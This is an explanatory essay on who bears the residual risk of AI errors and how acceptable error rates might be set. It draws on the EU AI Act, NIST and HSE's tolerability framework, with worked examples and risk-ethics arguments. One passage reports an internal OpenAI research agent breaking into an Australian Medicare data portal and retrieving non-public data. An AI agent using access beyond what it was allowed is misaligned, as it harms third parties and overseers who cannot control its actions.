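# Who Bears the Residual Risk of AI Errors, and What Error Rates Should Be Acceptable

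## What residual risk is and who can bear it

Every AI system in use makes some mistakes, and some of them hurt people. Developers test and retrain the system, and deployers have people check its output, but these safeguards don't remove all the risk. Safety engineers use the term "residual risk" for the risk of harm that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. Someone has to decide how much of it to allow, often by setting an acceptable error rate, which is the share of the system's decisions or actions that may be wrong. How high that rate can be depends on what a mistake does and who suffers it.

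Suppose a company sells a program that fills in tax returns. The program handles 100,000 returns a year and gets 1 in 100 wrong, and the average mistake costs somebody £300. That makes 1,000 mistakes a year, at a total cost of £300,000.

If each mistake makes the customer overpay, the loss falls on people who chose the program, presumably because it costs less than an accountant. They can weigh an average loss of £3 per return against that saving if the company tells them about the 1% error rate. If the program instead gets a digit of a reference number wrong, the £300 bill goes to a stranger. The error rate and the total loss are the same, but the stranger got no cheap tax return and had probably never heard of the company. In a third case, customers underpay and nobody notices. The treasury is then £300,000 short, and in a country with 30 million taxpayers, each of them makes up a penny.

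It is hard to give the same answer in every version about whether 1% is acceptable. For the customers, the answer depends mostly on price and honest disclosure. The company can't offer the stranger a discount, because the stranger isn't buying anything. The taxpayers each lose so little that none of them has a reason to complain. That is a problem too, because nobody is pressing the company to fix the fault, and its customers would rather it didn't.

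### From an error to a harm

An error is a wrong decision or action by the system. A harm is damage to a person or to something people value. Most errors cause no harm. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis of the draft European law, Schuett (2022) took harm to mean any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. On that reading, both a broken leg and a discriminatory rejection by hiring software can count as harms.

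The damage a system's errors do depends not only on the error rate but also on exposure (how many people its decisions reach, and how often) and severity (how bad the harm is). The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, describes risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Schuett breaks that probability down using ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether the hazardous event occurs, and on the chances of then avoiding or limiting the harm.

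That last factor does a lot of the work. The figures below are invented, and the error rate is 1% throughout.

| | Photo sorter | Drug-dose checker | Dose checker plus pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors a year | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of errors that harm someone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Harms a year | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Typical harm | An hour lost looking for a picture | An injury that needs treatment | An injury that needs treatment |

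The photo sorter makes ten times as many errors as the dose checker but does almost no damage. In the last column, a pharmacist reviews each dose and catches nine in ten of the errors that would have hurt a patient. Injuries fall from 50 to 5, though the software's error rate hasn't changed. A hospital that then drops the pharmacist to save money multiplies injuries by ten with the same model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the standard terms for these two levels of risk, inherent risk before safeguards and residual risk after them.

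The 5 is an expected value, so a year in which no patient is hurt would not reduce it to zero. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots that keep learning after release, points out that residual risk is the potential for harm, not the damage left after an accident.

An error rate also means little unless we know what it is a rate of. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that the European definition of risk uses the word "probability" without specifying which events to count. The dose checker is wrong on 1% of orders. If the errors are independent, a patient who receives 20 orders during a stay has a 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, chance of at least one error. The same product can therefore be described as "99% accurate" or as "wrong at some point for nearly one in five such patients", though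 most of those errors will have no effect.

Van Lier and colleagues would judge severity not only by the size of a single injury but also by the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether many small harms could add up to a serious one. They conclude that a fairly frequent failure can be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair, while a low probability does not by itself make an irreversible catastrophe acceptable. That seems right, so multiplying probability by severity is only the first step in an assessment. The product can be the same for a thousand billing mistakes and for one death, but few people would treat the two alike.

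### Who can be hurt, and who can pay

Users are the most visible group because they have a contract and can complain, but the harm from many AI systems falls on other people. When a program rejects a job applicant's CV, the employer is the user and the applicant is subject to the decision. A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot is a bystander. Human supervisors, such as the pharmacist above or the safety driver in a test car, can be physically injured in some jobs, and in nearly all jobs they can be blamed for machine errors they failed to catch. The public bears harm that is spread thinly across many people or that damages something everyone relies on, such as the treasury or the power grid. A third party is anyone harmed by a system they neither deployed nor chose to use, including the applicant, the pedestrian and most of the public.

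An AI system's developer, its deployer, an insurer of either, or the state can bear the financial cost of an injury, but the injury itself stays with the person harmed. A hospital's insurer can pay for a patient's treatment and lost wages, for example, but the patient still has a damaged kidney. Liability rules and insurance contracts determine which of these parties pays. If none of them does, the injured person also bears the financial cost.

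The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Its opening section, *Framing Risk* (2023), defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or other AI actor to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. *Framing Risk* also notes that residual risk directly affects end users and communities, and that the people harmed are not always users. The organisation therefore declares itself ready to bear a risk that will largely fall on other people, while its own share is the lawsuits and bad press.

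van Lier and colleagues therefore want more than a low total before they call a residual risk justified. They ask who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. They also draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi for a distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability: an organisation, a market or even a majority may accept a technology while the people it endangers lack information or any realistic alternative. The tax company could produce a great many satisfied customers, and they would be evidence about the customers.

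Treating a £300 loss the same whoever bears it is a reasonable starting point for an official who has to spread a fixed safety budget over many programmes, but it doesn't explain why a stranger should subsidise someone else's cheap tax return. It also isn't how people respond to risk. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reviewed the research for its own decision rules. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) reports that people will often run high risks voluntarily but are generally far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them and that they can do little to control.

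### One person's risk and the whole population's

Individual risk is the yearly chance that one particular person, usually the most exposed, is killed or seriously harmed. Societal risk is the chance of events that harm many people at once, together with the total harm across a population. HSE uses "societal risk" more narrowly, for multiple deaths in a single event. A system can look very safe in terms of individual risk but still have a bad societal risk.

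Suppose that 50 million people have an AI-controlled boiler (the figures are again invented). In one version, scattered faults kill five people a year. In another, nothing happens in most years, but there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a faulty update kills 500 people in a single night. Both versions average five deaths a year, and if everyone is equally exposed, each person's risk is 1 in 10 million a year in both. The two versions are identical in individual risk, yet a government would treat them very differently. The second pattern is a particular concern with software because identical copies of a model share the same flaws and can fail together, whereas a thousand human clerks mostly make unrelated mistakes.

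HSE accepts that low risks to each person can add up to a total that society will not tolerate, and it cites the political response to railway disasters. A low average can also hide a higher risk to some people. HSE put the public's yearly risk of death from domestic gas at 1 in 1,510,000 from 1994/5 to 1998/9, averaged over the whole population of Great Britain. That is below the one in a million a year that it uses as a guideline for a "broadly acceptable" risk of death. Gas deaths still remained a public concern, particularly where landlords skipped cheap safety checks on heaters and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE responded with enforcement action. An average over 50-odd million people does not show that these landlords saved money while their tenants bore the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning.

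HSE calls a risk "broadly acceptable" when people regard it as trivial in their daily lives. "Tolerable" refers to a willingness "by society as a whole to live with a risk" in return for benefits such as electricity, jobs or convenience, and in the confidence that someone is properly controlling it. A tolerable risk is still large enough to need attention, so HSE expects periodic review for as long as it lasts. If the benefit ends, there is no longer a reason to tolerate the risk. Calling a risk tolerable also doesn't imply that everyone exposed to it would agree to it.

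The definition that Schuett takes from ISO/IEC Guide 51 uses "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" interchangeably for the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Anyone judging a developer's claim that a residual risk is "acceptable" should therefore ask whether the developer means that the risk is negligible or that it is considerable but worth taking.

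### Rules that require a judgement and give no number

The EU AI Act puts that word into law. *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applications and some tools for law enforcement. The developer (called the "provider" in the Act) must reduce the risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is "judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to its purpose. Article 9 doesn't set those thresholds, and lawyers disagree about how demanding the wording is. Developers must consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, but Article 9 doesn't otherwise distinguish between harm to a customer and harm to a stranger.

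Schuett reads the article as a loop in which the developer assesses the risk, adds safeguards and assesses again. On this reading, the developer must stop development and deployment if no safeguard brings the residual risk down to an acceptable level. The developer also judges whether the risk is acceptable, and therefore whether to stop.

Guidance has not yet filled the gap. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk anywhere from the Act's original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) described the European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, as still to be finalised. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers developers of hiring software a compliance checklist that includes the question "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?" According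 to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

In the American framework, NIST is more open about leaving the matter to others. It states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", refers organisations to any existing legal, professional or sector rules, and tells them to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none. It also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. NIST is now revising the document, but the changes named in the introduction to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) concern misinformation, diversity and climate change,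 not risk tolerance.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, found that none of the European, American and Chinese rules puts a number on acceptable risk. They contrast this with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. They propose that a public authority set the permitted failure probability for a system and that engineers then test against it, so that the engineers do not also decide how much risk is acceptable.

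Different uses of AI need different error limits, since any rate strict enough for the dose checker would be pointless for the photo sorter. Aviation also sets its limits function by function. Leaving the choice to developers allows what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", in which a company picks a method of measuring risk that puts its product in a lighter category. A company can do this without being dishonest, by choosing the most convenient of several defensible methods.

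Until regulators or standards bodies supply the numbers, somebody has to work them out case by case, and the order of the steps matters. They first record who could be hurt, who gains and who agreed, because a test of acceptability chosen before that record exists will tend to suit whoever chose it. They then choose the test and calculate an error rate from a limit on harm. Next they compare that rate with the record of the people the system would replace, because a rate that looks alarming alone may be an improvement. They also have to decide how to divide the errors between false alarms (flagging a case that should not be flagged) and misses (failing to flag one that should be), since the two often hurt different people. Only then do they have a definite standard to test the system against. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, the calculation is much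 shakier because the worst events have never happened and there is no record to count from. The last step is to decide who pays for the remaining harm, although a company that expects to pay will probably have chosen a different error rate at the start.

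## Recording who is harmed, who benefits and who agreed

The invented tax program could have harmed any of three groups, and its 1% error rate was not enough to work out which. An official who has to approve such a system therefore starts with a record that has a separate line for each kind of error and each group it can hurt. A driverless taxi that brakes for a shadow mostly hurts its passengers, while one that fails to brake for a child hurts the child, so these errors get separate lines.

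Each line answers seven questions:

- Who suffers the harm?
- How bad is it, and can anyone reverse it?
- Does the same person benefit from the system?
- Did they agree to the risk?
- Could they have avoided it at a bearable cost?
- Did they have a say in the decision to use the system?
- Can they get redress?

The record needs to show separately whether people agreed to a risk and whether they could avoid it. For example, a benefit claimant can tick a consent box with no real way to refuse, and a cyclist who never agreed to driverless taxis may still be able to take another street.

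The questions build on a method that the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018). He starts by sorting everyone concerned into people exposed to the risk, people who benefit and people who decide. One person can hold several of these roles, and the next step is to look for ethically problematic combinations. A motorcyclist alone on a track holds all three roles, so few people worry about his rights. The troubling cases, which tend to occur together, are a person who is exposed but neither benefits nor decides, and a person who decides and benefits but is never exposed.

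### Three completed records

The first two columns below describe typical cases, and the third describes a real event from June 2026.

| | Pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi | Honest claimant flagged by a benefit-fraud detector | Australian agency whose data portal an AI agent breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or death | Payments stop, or a bill arrives for money not owed | Staff time and public trust; no known loss of patient data |
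| Reversible? | Often not | The money is, but an eviction may not be | Mostly |
| Benefits? | Perhaps, if the taxis make streets safer | Slightly, as a taxpayer | No |
| Agreed? | No | Ticked a box to get the payment | No |
| Could avoid it? | Only by staying away from roads | Only by not claiming | Partly, with better security |
| Had a say? | A vote, at most | A vote, at most | No |
| Redress? | A claim against the operator | An appeal, if the agency explains its decision | An apology; the legal position is unclear |

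The passenger's line in the record is much easier to fill in than the pedestrian's. She chose the taxi when she could have taken a bus, and she gets the ride. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit and dragged a woman in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) mentions the recall among several corrections that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. The woman had no such way to press for changes before the accident. Other victims are easy to leave out of the record. If a taxi stalls across the exit of a fire station and delays an engine, somebody in a burning flat nearby can be harmed and may never learn what caused the delay.

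When the fraud detector misses a fraudulent claim, it costs the treasury a payment, while a false alarm can stop the income of a household with no savings. The agency can refund the money after six months, but it can't undo an eviction in month three. The record should list children in the household separately, since they bear the loss without having agreed to anything. The agency decides whether to use the detector, and its accounts show the money recovered but not the rent that claimants miss.

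The agent in the last column was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to reconstruct what happened. Early on 19 June, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent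 the email.

OpenAI told the agency that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The known burden therefore fell on the agency's staff, who spent days and at least one night on investigation and repairs, and on the taxpayers who pay them. Whatever benefit the research task had went to OpenAI. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information has since become public, that OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response, and that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

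The delay changes two of the answers in the record, because for 83 days the agency could not close a weakness it didn't know about, and nobody can seek redress for a harm they haven't heard of. The severity entry for this kind of error should include what the agent could plausibly have reached as well as what it did reach, since Albanese himself said that a similar incident elsewhere might have more serious implications. Australia now plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government rapidly. The *Terms of Reference* from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) also required the government's review to consider whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties deter such incidents.

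### How common the pattern is

In all three records, the people exposed to the risk had little or no part in the decision. Three hand-picked cases can't show that this is typical, but two large studies from 2026 suggest a similar pattern.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists give anonymous ratings with reasons, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, the panel rated seven kinds of actor against 24 kinds of risk on two five-point scales. The vulnerability scale covered how exposed an actor is and how much the harm would hurt. The responsibility scale combined the actor's duty to act, ability to act and own contribution to the harm.

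On nearly all the risks, the median vulnerability score was 4 or 5 for both AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees who are subject to AI decisions but may not use the system themselves. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4, and companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 on most risks. The responsibility scores were 2 or 3 for affected stakeholders on most risks, but 4 or 5 for general-purpose developers and for governments, regulators and standards bodies.

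These are AI experts' opinions about harm rather than counts of it, and the study did not seek out pedestrians or benefit claimants for the panel. The panellists also agreed much more on extreme ratings than on moderate ones, reaching consensus (90% of ratings within one point of the median) on 81% of the pairings they rated extremely vulnerable but only 14% of those they rated moderately vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues note that a gap between who is vulnerable and who is responsible is normal in risky industries, since the public is also more vulnerable to aviation failures than the engineers are. Aviation narrows the gap with compulsory standards, enforcement and liability. They judge that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

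Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and these filings are one published record of what their AI might do wrong. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 18,229 filings from 328 companies with 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, sorted the incidents and the relevant passages of the filings into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether either filing mentioned that type of risk.

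For 950 of them, half the total, neither did. The filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. Companies never disclosed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. The more thinly a harm is spread, the less likely anyone is to make the company pay for it, and so the less it interests investors. Even among the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety failures and limitations, the relevant passages named only the company as harmed in 245.

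None of this shows that the companies broke the law, because the filings exist to protect investors. Even a general warning about AI mistakes could count as disclosure. But the databases depend on press coverage, and the sample leaves out private companies, including OpenAI. Disclosure has improved a good deal. The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For social system harms, however, it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. An official who needs a record of third-party harm can't get it from these filings.

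### Whether it should matter who is hurt

The seven columns are unnecessary if the limit should depend only on total harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxi company must choose between two braking settings. The cautious setting causes 10 serious injuries a year, all to passengers thrown forward by hard stops. The smooth setting causes 8, all to pedestrians. If only total harm counts, the company should choose the smooth setting. Choosing the cautious one means giving a pedestrian's injury at least 1.25 times the weight of a passenger's, and the company would owe the injured passengers an explanation for accepting two more injuries a year.

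There is a strong case for counting only the total harm. Each injured person matters equally, and a broken leg hurts a paying passenger as much as a bystander. A government also makes hundreds of such decisions, so always choosing the option with the least total harm should leave nearly everyone safer in the long run. If some people still lose, those who gain can compensate them.

The best-known number on the other side comes from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer. In 1969 he compared death rates with estimated benefits across a range of activities and suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted the curves to Starr's data. His involuntary curve rested on four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit assigned to it, so its position on the benefit axis was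 arbitrary. Without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit for involuntary activities, compared with a power of 1.8 for voluntary ones. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio separates them. On those fits, doubling the benefit would shrink the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk nearly twentyfold.

Starr's estimate of the benefits was shaky as well. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while Otway and Cohen used another plausible method and got no more than about $100. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important to whether people accept it, but they didn't believe the data could be used to quantify the effect. Even with better data, deaths from involuntary risks would only show what people put up with. Somebody who lived beside a power station in 1969 may have had no opportunity to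 accept or refuse the risk. Starr was also comparing levels of risk, not proposing an exchange rate between victims. If the taxi company used his ratio as an exchange rate, it would choose to injure 999 passengers to spare one pedestrian.

The legal scholar George Fletcher offered a reason that doesn't depend on what people tolerate. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he argued that a victim deserves compensation when somebody has imposed a risk on them that is greater than, or different in kind from, the risks they impose in return. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other, but a pilot also endangers the people under the flight path, who pose no comparable risk to the pilot. The pedestrian is in much the same position as the people on the ground, and so is Services Australia, which sends no agents into OpenAI's systems. However, Fletcher was writing about who should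 pay, and reciprocity alone can't set a limit on risk, because two drunk drivers impose reciprocal risks on each other that are still too high.

Hansson holds that everyone has a prima facie right (one that other considerations can override) not to be exposed to risk by others. Without exceptions this would stop all traffic, so he permits the exposure if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Exposing pedestrians to driverless taxis may well pass that test if the taxis hit fewer people than human drivers do, but Services Australia probably fails it. A lot depends on what counts as the system. If a developer can define it as "technological progress", every exposure will seem to benefit everybody, so a regulator should probably insist on a narrower definition, such as one fleet in one city.

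Asking for permission becomes impractical when many people are exposed to a risk. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that a rule of actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk, so one objector could keep all taxis off the road. Contractualist philosophers therefore ask what people could reasonably refuse. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He compares objections person by person, so a million passengers' small savings don't add up to outweigh one pedestrian's death. He judges a principle by the strongest individual objection to it, which usually comes from the person it would leave worst off.

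The strength of a person's objection to a risk depends on when it is measured. After a crash, the dead pedestrian's objection outweighs any passenger's convenience, and by that standard no taxi could ever run. Before the crash, each of a million residents may face a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, which is hard to reject if taxis are cheap and useful. But this makes a practice that kills one resident a year acceptable only because nobody knows who will die. If the company knew the name in advance, the same reasoning would forbid the practice. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, observes that societies spend far more to save an identified person than a statistical one, and that this is not easy to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same.

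People who judge a system by its total harms and benefits can account for many worries about distribution, because a £300 loss does more damage to a poor claimant than to a rich one, and fear and distrust count as harms too. Their argument that those who gain could compensate those who lose is less convincing. The pedestrian is no better off if the company could compensate her but doesn't, and if she has died, no payment can compensate her. The argument that everyone gains in the long run works only if different people lose each time, and the fraud detector may keep flagging the same households.

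These arguments support giving some extra weight to people who neither chose a risk nor gain from it, but not a large multiplier. If the choice is between injuring 10 passengers and injuring 8 pedestrians, it seems reasonable to spare the pedestrians because they didn't choose the risk. It is hard to see how the company could justify injuring 10 passengers to spare 1 pedestrian. Even someone who rejects any extra weight needs a record of who is harmed, who benefits and who agreed, because a company that bears none of the harm has little reason to reduce it, and total harm then rises.

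Van Lier and colleagues turn similar concerns into three conditions for accepting a residual risk: it must be limited, it must be justified, and the assessment must stay modifiable. The third condition means the record needs a date and someone with the power to reopen it. Their example is playground equipment that a designer could reasonably have judged safe, until rising temperatures made it hot enough to burn children. They propose introducing autonomous robots step by step, as a social experiment that people can alter or stop. They argue for these conditions but don't test them on a working system. They would also evaluate what a robot has learned in public settings before permitting it in private ones, so some of the early risk would fall on bystanders, which fits poorly with their own concern about who bears the risk. Public settings may be easier to supervise, but the record would need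 to give that reason in its entry for bystanders.

### How the record goes wrong

An average error rate can hide who is harmed. Suppose a fraud detector checks 100,000 honest claimants and wrongly flags 1,000 of them, a false-alarm rate of 1% (all figures are invented). If 5,000 of the claimants have irregular pay and the detector flags 10% of those, they account for 500 of the false alarms. The other 95,000 claimants share the remaining 500, a rate of about 0.5%. The agency can truthfully publish the 1%, but it describes neither group. The flagged claimants with irregular pay will probably still have it at the next check, so many of them will be flagged again. Recording the error rate separately for each group whose rate might differ would reveal the problem, provided that somebody thought of irregular pay in advance.

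Other victims never find out that they were harmed. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which causes cancer in five extra people per 1,000 exposed. The first causes a cancer so rare that doctors can tell who the five are. The second raises leukaemia cases from about 10 to 15, so there are clearly victims but nobody can name them. The third raises lung cancer cases from about 100 to 105, which statisticians can't distinguish from chance. Hiring software that wrongly turns down a few more applicants over 50 resembles the third chemical, since most applicants get rejected anyway. In such cases, an empty complaints file is weak evidence of safety. The employer would learn far more from pairs of test applications that are identical except for age.

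Deployers also tend to fill in the "agreed" column by counting clicks. A click on "accept" is decent evidence of consent when the person knew the risk, could have refused without serious loss, and was accepting only on their own behalf. A taxi passenger who scrolls past forty pages of terms may not know the risk. The benefit claimant can't refuse without losing rent money, and no passenger can accept the risk on the pedestrian's behalf. The entry should record what the person knew and what they would have lost by refusing, or that nobody asked them.

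The last common mistake is to list a human supervisor only as a safeguard, when the supervisor may also be blamed for the system's errors. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. They take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though they often had very limited control over what happened. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. They said she had been streaming a television show, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

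The pharmacist who reviews the dose checker's output could end up in the same position. If she alone covers 100,000 orders over 250 working days, she sees 400 a day, or one every 72 seconds in an eight-hour shift without breaks. About four of the 400 will be wrong. Before the hospital credits her with catching nine in ten of the dangerous errors, it should record how long she has, how much of the patient's notes she can see, and whether she can hold back an order on her own authority. If she can't do the job in the time, the record should list her among the people at risk.

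## Choosing a test of acceptable risk

A finished record might show that cyclists share the road with driverless taxis they didn't order, but it doesn't show how much risk to them is too much. The official needs a test to decide that, and a system can pass one reasonable test and fail another.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, draws on research into the tests that health, safety and environmental regulators use, and describes three basic kinds. An equity-based test rests on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and in practice it usually becomes a cap on the risk to any one person. A utility-based test compares the cost of a safeguard with the value of the harm it prevents. A technology-based test is met when the operator uses state-of-the-art controls. HSE still publishes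 the document as the account of how it makes decisions.

### How each test fails on its own

A cap protects the cyclist however useful the taxis are to everyone else. But to show that nobody's risk exceeds it, assessors often have to assume unrealistic worst cases. HSE reports the objection that this systematically overestimates the risk, which alarms people and leads to spending out of proportion to the benefit. A cap can also be too lenient, because it gives a company already below it no reason to spend more, even on a software patch that would save a life.

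Comparing costs with benefits would show that the cheap patch is worth making, but it sets no upper limit on risk. If the taxis save enough passengers enough time, the total benefit can justify almost any danger to the people who cycle past the depot. The comparison also ignores the moral objections of some people, who think certain hazards are wrong however large the benefits.

A rule that demands the best available technology ignores cost. HSE's example is a furniture factory that would have to install the same clean rooms as a medicines plant. With AI, the rule seems at least as likely to be too lenient. The best fraud detector on the market would pass even if it wrongly stopped payments to 1 in 20 honest claimants.

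### The tolerability framework

HSE's framework, the tolerability of risk, uses all three tests. HSE draws it as a triangle with the highest risks at the top. The top is the unacceptable region, where the operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. The bottom is the broadly acceptable region, where the regulator doesn't usually ask for more safeguards. Between them is the tolerable region, where an operator may run a risk only if it assesses the risk properly and makes it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

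The boundary of the top region is a cap, so an operator can't use the benefits of its product to excuse exceeding it. Below the cap, ALARP is a cost-benefit test deliberately biased towards safety, and HSE expects operators to follow good practice as a minimum, whatever their risk estimates. An operator below the cap must therefore still add any cheap safeguards that remain.

A system's place in the triangle depends on whose risk the assessor measures. HSE usually works with hypothetical people whose habits expose them to the hazard. For a nuclear site, these might include a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats the greatest plausible amount of the local food that the plant's discharges affect most, and someone who stands at the point of highest dose throughout an accidental release. The operator then checks whether any real person falls outside these profiles. For driverless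 taxis, the profiles might include a courier who cycles the fleet's busiest streets all day and a wheelchair user whom the sensors recognise less reliably than other pedestrians.

### The limits and where they came from

HSE's figures all concern death.

| What the limit covers | Limit per year |
|---|---|
| Risk to a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk to a member of the public, imposed "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 |
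| Broadly acceptable risk to anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of an accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |

The framework began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. It judged that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Coal-face miners, roofers and offshore oil workers were near that level, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and demolition workers exceeded it. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, and noted that this happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the chance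 of being electrocuted at home, a risk that doesn't make people change how they live.

None of these figures measures what people would agree to. Like Starr's data, the worker limit reflects the risks people put up with, in this case those of dangerous jobs. The public limit is the worker limit divided by ten.

HSE also applies a stricter public limit where one is achievable. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for existing industry but adopted Barnes's figure as its benchmark for new nuclear stations. When a council asks about new homes near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most developments where the individual risk exceeds 1 in 100,000, because refusing permission costs far less than altering existing homes and plants. The same reasoning applies to an AI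 system before deployment, so 1 in 100,000 looks like a better starting point for bystanders than 1 in 10,000.

The limit for large accidents comes from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial sites on the Thames. HSE studied the danger to the surrounding population, the operators made improvements, and after debates in Parliament ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE developed the limit using FN curves, which plot the expected frequency of events killing N or more people against N. The nuclear document applies the same frequency, 1 in 5,000, to an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, so the threshold of 50 deaths seems to have less basis in the Canvey case than the frequency does.

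The faulty update to the invented boilers would exceed a limit of this kind, although each owner's risk is only a tenth of the broadly acceptable level. A 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 500 people is 50 times the limit for accidents killing 50 or more. HSE wrote the limit for single industrial sites, so a regulator would have to decide to extend it to products in millions of homes.

### Why the individual limits "rarely bite"

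HSE describes its numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and warns that its guideline for large accidents may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It also says that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". HSE chose those limits with the activities that are hardest to control in mind, and most British industries do much better. In construction, for example, the yearly risk of death in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, more than 20 times lower than the limit for workers.

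Public concern also tends to force action long before the risk to any individual reaches the cap. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that sell adventure activities, although the historical death rate was low. Australia's plan for an AI regulator similarly followed a data breach whose direct effects its prime minister called minor.

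An AI company can truthfully advertise that it complies with the individual limits and still cause many deaths. If delivery robots exposed every resident of a city of one million to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death, they would only just meet the limit for the public and would kill about 100 people a year. The limit applies to the most exposed person and, rather than being a target, marks the level of risk at which the operator must stop.

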